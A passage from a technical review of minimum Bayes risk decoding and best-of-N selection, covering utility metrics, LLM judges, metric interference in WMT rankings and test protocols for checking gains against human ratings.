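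| Utility | Gain in its own score, 256 pseudo-references | Off-target average, 4 pseudo-references | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.9 | −0.71 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| chrF | 2.0 | −0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| BERTScore | 1.9 | −0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| BLEURT | 7.4 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| COMET | 8.0 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The off-target average improved with every increase in the number of pseudo-references, whichever utility was used. With COMET as the utility, the loss of BLEU shrank from 1.3 points to 0.5. Soetedjo and colleagues note this improvement, but their warning is about a larger search, which this experiment did not test because the number of candidates stayed at 256.

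The warning may still be correct for candidates, since averaging leaves each candidate's own bias in place. Testing this would require keeping the pseudo-references fixed while increasing the number of candidates from, say, 16 to 4,096, and tracking human ratings or metrics other than the utility. Freitag and colleagues varied the numbers of candidates and pseudo-references separately and expected further gains beyond 1,000 candidates, but they judged those results by BLEURT, which was also the utility.

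### Repairing the utility matrix

Soetedjo and colleagues also propose a repair. They arrange the utilities in a matrix M with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference, then rescale all entries by the same mean and standard deviation. Ordinary MBR decoding returns the candidate whose row has the highest average. The repair first simplifies the matrix with singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

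M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern is the product of a list of candidate scores, u, and a list of pseudo-reference weights, v, scaled by the pattern's strength, σ. Soetedjo and colleagues keep only the strongest one, two or three patterns, rebuild the matrix from them and average each row. They reason that real agreement forms a few broad patterns and the rest is noise.

With a single pattern, this is equivalent to taking a weighted average. The score of candidate i is then proportional to

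Σⱼ vⱼ · mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is its rescaled utility against pseudo-reference j and vⱼ is that pseudo-reference's weight in the first pattern (with signs chosen so that the weights have a positive average). Pseudo-references that fit the dominant pattern count for more, and erratic ones for less.

This can reduce noise in individual comparisons, but it doesn't remove systematic bias. The utility may give a candidate the same bonus against every pseudo-reference, or a bonus for a flaw the candidate shares with many of them. Either kind of bonus forms a single broad pattern, which the repair can't distinguish from real agreement.

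The next table shows how the repair changed the off-target average with 256 pseudo-references. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Utility | One pattern kept | Two patterns | Three patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060* | +0.014 |
| BERTScore | +0.086* | +0.039* | +0.060* |
| BLEURT | +0.210* | +0.124* | +0.063 |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |

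Keeping one pattern helped most with BLEURT, where it gave up 1.0 of BLEURT's 7.4 points and recovered 0.56 of the 1.4 BLEU points lost. For comparison, going from 4 to 256 pseudo-references raised the off-target average by 0.84 on the same scale. With COMET, keeping one pattern preserved almost all of the 8-point COMET gain, but BLEU did not recover. Both methods returned equally good translations, usually the same one, for about 1,780 of the 2,037 sentences.

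With BLEU as the utility, the repair made results worse no matter how many patterns it kept. In one example, for a customer's question about paying "duties or customs", the repaired method returned a German sentence about "duties or duties". Soetedjo and colleagues suggest that the useful information in overlap scores is spread across many patterns. The first pattern accounts for 48% of the variation in BLEU's matrix, compared with 77% in COMET's. With only four pseudo-references, keeping one pattern lowered the off-target average for all five utilities.

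Further tests gave similarly mixed results. For German to English, BERTScore gained 0.343 with one pattern, while chrF didn't improve with any number of patterns. In summarization, the repair significantly improved BERTScore and, in one setting, ROUGE-1. The best number of patterns varied, so a developer would have to choose it using separate data. Soetedjo and colleagues used no human raters, so it's unclear whether the repair makes translations better or only brings the metrics closer together.

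### Asking a language model to compare

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the utility for general chatbot requests. Their main judge, Prometheus-2-7B, takes the request, a rubric, a candidate and a reference answer, then generates an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. It can also score without a reference, so the researchers could compare MBR decoding and best-of-N using the same judge.

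Five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each wrote 30 candidates per request. GPT-4o judged the selected answers on two tests. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an answer beats GPT-4's, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

| Selection method | AlpacaEval 2.0, percentage points | MT-Bench, points |
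|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with a dense embedder | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |

MBR decoding also beat best-of-N on average with each of the five other judges tested on MT-Bench. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, best-of-N gained 0.06 points and MBR decoding gained 0.41. The dense embedder performed worst of the utilities. Wu and colleagues suspect that embedders, trained to separate broadly different texts, miss small differences between similar answers. The embedder also tended to select longer answers.

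Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for MBR decoding's advantage over best-of-N. Judges may grade more accurately when they have a reference, even an imperfect one, and averaging 30 scores may smooth out individual mistakes. Averaging also breaks ties, which must be common when a judge can give 30 candidates only five different scores. Their experiments don't separate these effects. One could separate them by having the judge score each candidate 30 times without a reference and averaging the results. Both methods would then use about the same number of judgments, whereas MBR decoding now needs about 900 per request and best-of-N only 30.

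GPT-4o may share some preferences with the judges, although Wu and colleagues report that a human study supported their automatic results. The gains were larger for writing than for mathematics and code. The win rate for the model they examined leveled off at about 20 candidates.

A method that takes less compute is to show a language model all the candidates at once and have it pick the one most consistent with the rest. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues introduced this in 2023 in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. It requires one extra call, usually to the same model that wrote the candidates, and no numerical utility.

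With eight candidates, the method nearly matched an exact vote where one was possible. Using Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 90.4% for voting, and 37.4% on competition problems, compared with 37.9%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of PaLM 2-L's answers rated truthful rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7% with the method. Shuffling the candidates had little effect on the results.

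But the model only approximates a count. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell when the number of candidates increased from 8 to 16, which Chen, Aksitov and colleagues attribute to long prompts and imperfect counting. They also found that asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised ROUGE scores by one to two points, but that instruction turns the method back into selection by a learned judge. Even with the original instruction, the model reads all the candidates together, so a persuasive passage in one could influence its choice, a weakness that a program counting matching answers doesn't have.

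### Meta's hybrid utility

Meta combines an embedding measure with word overlap to draft interpretations of regulations for its engineers. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, define the utility as

u = α · (embedding similarity) + (1 − α) · (ROUGE-L)

where ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. In Meta's system α is 0.65. Four language models each write a draft at four temperatures, giving 16 candidates. If the best average utility is below 0.8, the system marks the case as ambiguous and returns no draft. Lawyers review every draft before use.

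On public benchmarks, Fang and colleagues selected from eight candidates from two models and required an answer every time. A language model rated 80.3% of the selected TruthfulQA answers both true and informative, compared with 76.5% for universal self-consistency and 69.5% for greedy decoding. On five legal classification tasks, accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 39.2% for universal self-consistency and 35.1% for greedy decoding.

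In Meta's test of its own product, two legal experts compared drafts without knowing their origin. The system's drafts won 30 comparisons and lost 7 against drafts that lawyers had written without AI. Meta did not disclose the prompts or legal texts, and the results include only cases on which both experts agreed. The format also favored the system, because the experts saw isolated passages and human drafts lost credit for omitting definitions that the lawyers had given elsewhere in the document. The system did worse on citations, with uncited references in 25.2% of its drafts and 12.4% of the human ones.

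Even when overlap is added to embedding similarity, a wrong detail may lower the score only slightly. If a 20-word clause says "60 days" where the pseudo-reference says "30 days", ROUGE-L falls from 1 to 0.95. With Meta's weights, this lowers the utility by less than 0.02, apart from any change in the embedding similarity. A candidate with the wrong deadline could easily make up the difference with more typical phrasing.

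### Testing a utility before using it

A developer can look for such blind spots by inserting known errors and measuring the effect, as Amrhein and Sennrich did with COMET. The following procedure extends their method to other tasks.

1. Collect 100 or more typical prompts with outputs that a person has checked. For each prompt, draw pseudo-references from the model that will be in use, and keep them fixed.
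2. Make copies of each output with a single serious error, such as a changed number, a wrong name, a missing "not" or a deleted condition.
3. Make other copies with harmless changes, such as a synonym, a different sentence order or a full paraphrase.
4. Compute the average utility of every version against the same pseudo-references. Include an unrelated text as a check, since its score should fall sharply.
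5. Count how often a version with a serious error scores higher than a correct paraphrase. A small drop in the average score is not enough if ordinary rewording changes the score more.
6. Add features that should earn nothing, such as repetition, confident phrasing or extra length. If the score rises, selection will favor them.
7. Insert the same error into 10%, 25% and 50% of the pseudo-references, and note when the flawed version starts to win.
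8. Run the full selection with two different kinds of utility and read the cases where they disagree. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to insert.

If the utility fails on one kind of error, adding a separate check may be easier than retraining the utility. For example, a program can compare the numbers in the source text with those in each candidate and remove candidates that don't match before selection. It needs rules for equivalent forms such as "3 pm" and "15:00". Without such rules, Amrhein and Sennrich's simple check wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers.

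## Checking the gain with human raters and unrelated metrics

Inserting errors shows which mistakes a utility misses, but not whether the outputs it selects are better overall. The utility's own score can't show this either, because selection raises it even when quality stays the same. Researchers have therefore often scored the selected outputs with a different metric. This works only if the two metrics don't share the same errors, but translation metrics often share them because developers train similar networks on similar human ratings.

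### When metrics improve and human ratings don't

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested whether a second metric is a sufficient check. The researchers drew 128 translations per source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics to select one, with reference-based metrics for MBR decoding and QE metrics for best-of-N. Greedy decoding was the baseline. The table shows some of the automatic scores, averaged over all tested language pairs. Higher is better in every column.

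| Selection method | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| Best-of-N with MetricX-QE | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |

A developer who selected outputs with MetricX and checked them with XCOMET-XXL would have seen a gain of 3.2 points. CometKiwi would also have shown a gain, but COMET-22 and BLEURT would have shown a slight loss, and chrF a large one.

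Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili. Each translation received between 0 and 25 error points, so lower scores are better. The same rater scored all translations of a given segment, so a strict rater affected all methods equally. No second rater scored the same translations, so the study can't show how consistent the ratings were.

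Human raters did not generally rate translations selected with a single metric better than greedy ones, and they rated some significantly worse. This happened for MBR decoding with MetricX for Chinese to English and with IndicCOMET for Malayalam, and for best-of-N with MetricX-QE for Malayalam and with AfriCOMET-QE for Swahili. Other neural metrics had rated these translations significantly better than the greedy ones.

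The losses came mainly from accuracy errors. The next table shows the average error points for user reviews translated from Chinese into English. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

| Selection method | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.23 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MBR with MetricX | 2.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
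| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 2.24 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 2.83 |
| Best-of-N with MetricX-QE | 2.20 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 2.71 |

All three selection methods more than halved the fluency errors and nearly doubled the accuracy errors. But for English-to-German user reviews, selecting with MetricX cut accuracy errors from 2.32 points to 0.89.

MBR decoding can choose a fluent mistranslation, as it did for one Chinese sentence. The speaker has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers "not yet" and says it can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave an awkward but accurate translation. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a smoother sentence in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". Nothing in the source is about stock, and the rater gave this version 10 penalty points for accuracy, the equivalent of two major errors.

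MetricX, where lower scores are better, gave the wrong version 0.26 and the greedy one 0.66. It rated the wrong version better even when given a human reference, so poor pseudo-references can't be the whole explanation. CometKiwi and COMET-22 both rated the greedy version better.

### Selecting with several metrics at once

Because the metrics disagreed about such mistakes, Kovacs and colleagues tried combining them. They ranked the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 on each metric. One rule returned the candidate with the best average rank, and others used the median, 75th percentile or worst rank. Using ranks avoids problems when one metric's scores vary over a much wider range than another's.

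An invented example with four candidates shows how different biases can cancel. Three metrics each overrate candidates with a different kind of flaw, but all three rank the sound candidate second.

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 3 |
| Flaw B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 | 3 |
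| Flaw C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 | 2 | 3 |

No metric ranks the sound candidate first, but every rule selects it. If metric 2 had the same bias as metric 1, and therefore the same ranks, flaw A would have ranks of 0, 0 and 2. Its average rank would be 0.67 and its median rank 0, so the average and median rules would both select it. The worst-rank rule would still select the sound candidate, because metric 3 ranks flaw A third. However, under the worst-rank rule, one unreliable metric can cause a good output to be rejected.

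Kovacs and colleagues also tried a two-step method. It first keeps the candidates with the highest QE scores, for instance 32 out of 128, and then uses MBR decoding to choose among them. If those 32 are also the only pseudo-references, the number of comparisons falls from 16,384 to 1,024.

In the human evaluation, the best method overall was averaging ranks over all the metrics whose licenses allow commercial use. These included MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi and several overlap measures. This ensemble had significantly fewer error points than greedy decoding (p < 0.001) and the best score for every language pair except English to Hindi. On the Chinese user reviews it had 2.06 error points, 1.35 of them for accuracy, so it lost little accuracy for its gain in fluency. On news it did slightly worse than greedy decoding, with 2.16 points to greedy decoding's 1.95 for German and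 3.90 to 3.56 for Chinese.

For the shipping sentence, the ensemble returned an accurate translation that was a little clumsier than the greedy one. Raters didn't evaluate the median or worst-rank rules, so it's unknown whether people would prefer them.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the ensemble works because its members have different biases. Ensembles often scored well even on metrics they didn't contain, which supports this explanation. But combining metrics also reduces random noise, and the human results don't separate the two effects.

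### Why earlier raters preferred MBR decoding

The results for single metrics conflict with earlier human studies, including one by Freitag and colleagues in which professional translators preferred MBR decoding with BLEURT to beam search. Kovacs and colleagues considered three explanations for the conflict.

The researchers think that translation models may have improved so much that selection has less to fix. If earlier gains came mostly from smoother wording, a model that already writes fluently would benefit less, while the metric's mistakes would do as much harm as before. Raters gave the greedy translations better scores than the human references in all six language pairs, which fits this explanation. But the study used only one translation model, so it didn't test the explanation. A direct test would apply the same selection methods to an older and a newer model and have the same raters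 score both sets of translations.

The test material could also have been unfamiliar to the metrics, since it included speech transcripts and social media posts. Kovacs and colleagues checked this by splitting the German and Chinese results by type of text and found no clear pattern.

Kovacs and colleagues used their existing ratings to estimate whether another metric might have done better. They measured how well each metric's scores matched those ratings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. For Chinese to English, MetricX with pseudo-references reached 0.289, BLEURT 0.271 and the best single metric, XCOMET-XL, 0.336. An average of three metrics reached 0.348. They therefore doubt that a different single metric would have changed the result much. The estimate is rough because it covers only translations that one of the tested methods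 had already chosen, which may not resemble what BLEURT or XCOMET-XL would have selected from all 128.

### How selection changes what a score means

A metric can be a fair guide to quality until developers use it to select outputs. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem "metric interference", which occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. It is direct when they use the metric to select outputs and indirect when they use it in training, for example to filter the data.

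To see how interference affects individual scores, they started with an improvement that didn't involve any metric, comparing the 70-billion-parameter version of the translation model Tower-v2 with the 7-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding for both. From English to Chinese, COMET and chrF agreed on which version was better for more than 70% of segments. They then compared the smaller model's greedy outputs with its outputs from MBR decoding with COMET. The two metrics agreed on about 63% of segments, and on roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell.

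Even where chrF showed no change, selecting with COMET raised COMET scores by almost 2 points on average. In an ordinary comparison of two systems, a gain of that size would suggest that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time, but it doesn't imply this when COMET was used to select the outputs. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though by less, so COMET would be a poor check on BLEURT. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET scores with human ratings.

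Using QE metrics to filter training data did less damage. The researchers used different metrics to select 80,000 examples from 10 million, then trained a small model on each selection. Each metric tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection, but filtering beat random selection on most metrics, including overlap measures. The researchers couldn't establish which filter was best.

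Language models acting as judges had the same problem. The table shows Chinese-to-English results with two such judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, as utilities. Higher is better in every column.

| Selection method | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
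| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge gave higher scores to the translations that the other had selected, while COMET and chrF scored them lower. Agreement between two language-model judges is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Without human ratings for these translations, the lower COMET scores don't prove that quality fell.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates the COMET score a translation would have received if COMET hadn't been used to select it. They train a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict COMET scores from several other metrics. The training examples come from systems that didn't use COMET, so selection hasn't distorted the usual relationship between the metrics. To evaluate a system that did use COMET, they replace its COMET scores with the predictions. The method needs no human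 ratings, but the predictions can still be partly inflated if they rely on metrics related to COMET.

They tested it on a system that had used COMET for MBR decoding in a 2024 competition. That system came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. They measured how closely each method matched human judgments of whether the system was better than its rivals, giving credit for similar confidence as well as for picking the same winner. A perfect match scores 1.

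| Evaluation method | All rivals | Strongest rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust barely improved on the COMET scores it was meant to correct. Switching to XCOMET or MetricX, as is usually advised, did slightly worse than keeping COMET. A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from more systems reached 0.8656, but the researchers found that combination by comparing variants on the same test data. On this evidence, MintAdjust can't replace human ratings.

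### Systems that rose in automatic rankings

The 2024 competition was part of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems from companies and universities every year. In 2025 its organizers tried to limit the bias by combining five automatic judges: two language models, two reference-based metrics and one QE metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that the resulting ranking might still favor systems that rerank their outputs with QE metrics or MBR decoding. It also noted that the scores of learned metrics are highly correlated, and that some teams had optimized their systems with the language-model judging method meant to reduce the bias.

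*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human ratings changed the ranking considerably. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, ranked first by automatic scoring in all but one of the language pairs that people later rated. The human ratings put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first overall, and in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. The organizers suspect that Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic scores were too high because its developers had trained it to score well on XCOMET and a language-model judge. It was still a strong system, and in 10 pairs it was the best of the systems small and open enough for the competition's restricted category.

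Its automatic and human scores differed most in Egyptian Arabic, where it had the best automatic score but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. The organizers observed that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that QE metrics would probably miss because their input usually doesn't specify which language variety the user wanted.

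Shy-hunyuan-MT shows the effect of training on metrics, not of reranking. Two versions of Cohere's Command A offer a closer comparison. The organizers prompted the ordinary model, while a competing entry, CommandA-WMT, added preference training, reasoning and MBR decoding. People rated both versions on a 0–100 scale in seven language pairs. The table omits Maasai, where both scored below 2. The best system has an automatic score of 1, and higher scores are worse.

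| Language pair | Automatic, ordinary | Automatic, WMT entry | Human, ordinary | Human, WMT entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

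The automatic score improved in all six pairs, but the human rating rose in four and fell in two. The automatic scores didn't distinguish Czech, where the human rating rose 6 points, from Arabic, where it fell 39. The entry combined MBR decoding with other methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either change came from MBR decoding.

Some systems that used reranking still did well with human raters. Algharb, which used MBR decoding and quality estimation, had the highest human rating for English to Chinese, at 88.4. In Ukrainian, Algharb and another reranking system, Wenyiil, shared the top group with Gemini. A high automatic score for a reranked system is therefore hard to interpret, but it isn't a sign of poor quality.

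For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) stopped using automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate. It planned human evaluation for every system except obviously broken ones, and it planned no preliminary automatic ranking.

Some metrics may now be too weak to check a gain among good translations, even if no one has used them to select outputs. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used the 2025 human ratings for translations of about 200 English paragraphs into each of Chinese and Russian. For each paragraph, they drew eight translations by different systems and checked which one each automatic judge would choose. QE metrics picked the translation people had rated highest 11% to 18% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

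Language models that compared the translations two at a time did better, choosing the highest-rated translation in 14% to 22% of cases for Chinese and 28% to 37% for Russian. Each model compared every pair in both orders, and the translation with the highest number of wins minus losses ranked first. Reversing the order changed the result for about 10% to 14% of pairs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but for more than 40% with GPT-4o mini when it reasoned before answering.

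These figures may understate how good the metrics are, because some of the 2025 systems had used metrics in training or reranking, which distorts their scores. Human ratings are also noisy. Among annotators who rated the same control texts, the average pairwise correlation was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian. A researcher who rechecked some of the Serbian annotations found correct passages marked as errors and nonexistent words left unmarked. A small human study without repeated ratings can therefore mislead a developer too.

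### A test protocol

The following protocol applies to any free-text task. For questions with known answers, accuracy against the answer key can replace the human ratings.

1. **Separate the data.** Choose the utility, the number of candidates and any ensemble on one set of prompts, and test on another. Otherwise the winner's curse will flatter the winning setup.

2. **Include simple baselines.** Compare the selected output with greedy decoding and with one random sample. To learn whether agreement itself helps, also run best-of-N on the same candidates, if possible with the same judge scoring outputs without a reference.

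3. **List every metric that influenced the system.** Include those used for data filtering and training as well as selection. Report their scores if they are useful, but don't count them, or close relatives of them, as evidence of improvement.

4. **Add metrics from other families.** An overlap measure and a language-model judge from another developer would complement a trained metric such as COMET. If all of them improve, the gain is more likely to be real. If only overlap falls, the system may have chosen good but unusual wording, as in Freitag and colleagues' BLEURT experiment, and only people can settle the matter.

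5. **Measure a known improvement for comparison.** Score a small and a large version of the same model without selection, as Pombal and colleagues did, and note how much each metric rises. Suppose the larger model gains 2 points on the utility and 1 on an unrelated metric. If selection gains 4 points on the utility and nothing on the unrelated metric, much of that gain is probably an artifact.

6. **Try several values of N.** Draw 256 candidates per prompt once, then run the selection on subsets of 4, 16, 64 and all 256. In MBR decoding, also vary the number of candidates while keeping the pseudo-references fixed. People should rate outputs from at least the smallest, a middle and the largest N. If the utility keeps rising while the human ratings level off or fall, use a smaller N.

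7. **Have people rate a random sample.** Hide which method produced each output, shuffle the order, and show raters the source and its context. Let the same person rate all versions of a prompt, and have a second person repeat part of the work to measure consistency.

8. **Choose the sample size in advance.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 7.8 · s²/d² prompts, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between two versions of the same prompt. If s is 4 error points, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes about 500 prompts, and detecting 0.25 takes about 2,000. A pilot study can estimate s.

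9. **Score accuracy and fluency separately.** Decide before the test how large a loss of accuracy would be acceptable. A single total can hide a serious loss behind smoother wording, and raters who never see the source will miss it altogether.

10. **Read the outputs on which the metrics disagree most.** In the 2025 WMT data, the five automatic judges differed by at least six tenths of the ranking on 24% of translated paragraphs. Keep these cases out of the average from step 7, because they are not a random sample.

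## Combining agreement with a learned score

Several methods combine best-of-N with consensus. A judge's score can identify a correct answer that few samples reach, and agreement among the samples can expose an output that the judge scores too highly. The methods differ mainly in how easily a high score can outweigh a lack of agreement.

### Adding average utility to the score

The simplest combination is a sum. Jinnai and colleagues call their version MBR-BoN:

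ŷ = argmaxᵢ [ r(x, yᵢ) + β · (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ) ]

The first term is the judge's score, and the second is the average utility from MBR decoding, multiplied by a weight β that the developer sets. The rule is best-of-N when β is zero and approaches MBR decoding as β grows.

Suppose a user asks how to store cooked rice and the model writes three answers. Answer A is confident and well written but says that rice keeps for a week at room temperature. Answer B is accurate and complete. Answer C is accurate but doesn't say how long rice keeps. The utilities, which are invented for this example, are 0.2 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, 0.8 between B and C, and 1 between any answer and itself.

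| Answer | Judge score | Average utility | Total, β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.57 | **0.90** | **1.18** | 2.03 | 3.73 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.13 | **2.13** | 4.13 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.03 | **4.33** |

The rule returns answer B for any β between 1 and 3. With a smaller β it returns the dangerous answer, and with a larger β it returns the most typical one, which is less useful. Neither best-of-N nor MBR decoding alone would have returned B.

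Now suppose the pool contains two more copies of A. The average utilities become 0.74 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.66 for C. Answer A has both the highest score and the highest agreement, so it wins for any value of β.

### Why average utility measures distance from the samples

Jinnai and colleagues prove that MBR decoding picks the candidate closest to the whole set of samples in Wasserstein distance. This is the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between outputs, where moving one unit from y to y′ costs C(y, y′). They set the cost to −u(y, y′), so moving probability between similar texts is cheap. The proof is short:

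1. A rule that always returns yᵢ is a distribution with probability 1 on yᵢ. The samples form a distribution with probability 1/N on each yⱼ.
2. All the probability starts at yᵢ, and each yⱼ must receive 1/N of it. Only one plan does this, which is to move 1/N from yᵢ to every yⱼ.
3. The plan costs (1/N) Σⱼ C(yᵢ, yⱼ), which equals −(1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ).
4. The candidate with the lowest cost is therefore the one with the highest average utility.

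MBR-BoN thus subtracts β times this distance from the judge's score. Reinforcement learning commonly uses a similar penalty with KL divergence as the distance. For a rule that always returns y, the KL divergence from the model is −log p(y | x), which depends only on the probability of that exact text, not on how many similar texts the model writes.

Jinnai and colleagues point out that KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as completely different outputs. KL values also vary widely, ranging from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses to one prompt about Broadway actors. With a very large KL penalty, the rule would return the most probable output, which for translation models is often an empty string. When Jinnai and colleagues tested a KL version of their method, it barely improved on best-of-N.

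They also checked whether average utility or log probability correlates more strongly with an output's distance from the center of the samples. The correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85 for average utility, and between 0.04 and 0.10 for log probability. This comparison is biased toward average utility, because the researchers computed both the utility and the distance from the same text embeddings.

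A later paper, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), explains why a distance penalty might protect against a flawed judge. It shows that, for a randomized version of the rule, the penalty is equivalent to preparing for the worst errors the judge could make within a certain limit. The idea is easiest to see for a single candidate. If the judge's error changes by at most β for each unit of distance between two outputs, a candidate's error can exceed the pool's average error by at most β times the candidate's average distance from the pool. Subtracting this amount from the judge's score gives the lowest quality the candidate could have, apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate. MBR-BoN picks the candidate with the highest guaranteed quality.

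The assumption fails if the judge can make very different errors on two similar texts. For example, an embedding may place two answers close together even though one contains a wrong dose, and the judge may overrate only the wrong one.

### Tests of MBR-BoN

Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN on general instructions and on two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model wrote 128 responses per prompt, and three reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, served as judges. A fourth reward model, Eurus, served as a proxy for true quality. On the general instructions, the judges' rankings correlated with Eurus's at 0.32 to 0.40.

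The researchers chose β for each judge and data set using 1,000 separate prompts, and the values ranged from 0.05 to 20. The values vary partly because the judges score on different scales, and a judge with widely spread scores needs a larger β to give agreement the same influence. For OASST they always chose 20, the highest value they tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

MBR-BoN scored higher than both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings. In another test with a different reference model, it matched but did not beat best-of-N when the judge had learned from 4,000 of the labeled comparisons used to train the reference model. This shared training data probably left little for agreement to correct.

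The main weakness of these tests is that Eurus is itself a learned judge. The researchers also used it to choose β, so the method may be tuned to produce outputs that Eurus scores highly. They acknowledge that human evaluation would be desirable.

Ichihara and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two more judges. They measured how often Eurus rated each method's output higher than best-of-N's, counting ties as half a win. The table shows the results for the harmlessness prompts. A value above 50 means the method beat best-of-N with that judge.

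| Judge | Correlation with Eurus | One random sample | MBR decoding | MBR-BoN | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 49.9 | 51.6 |

With SHP-Large as the judge, best-of-N did slightly worse than a random sample, and adding agreement helped a lot. With RM-Mistral-7B, adding agreement made no difference, and replacing the judge with agreement made results much worse. Standard errors are up to 1.6 points, so a 2-point lead may be due to chance.

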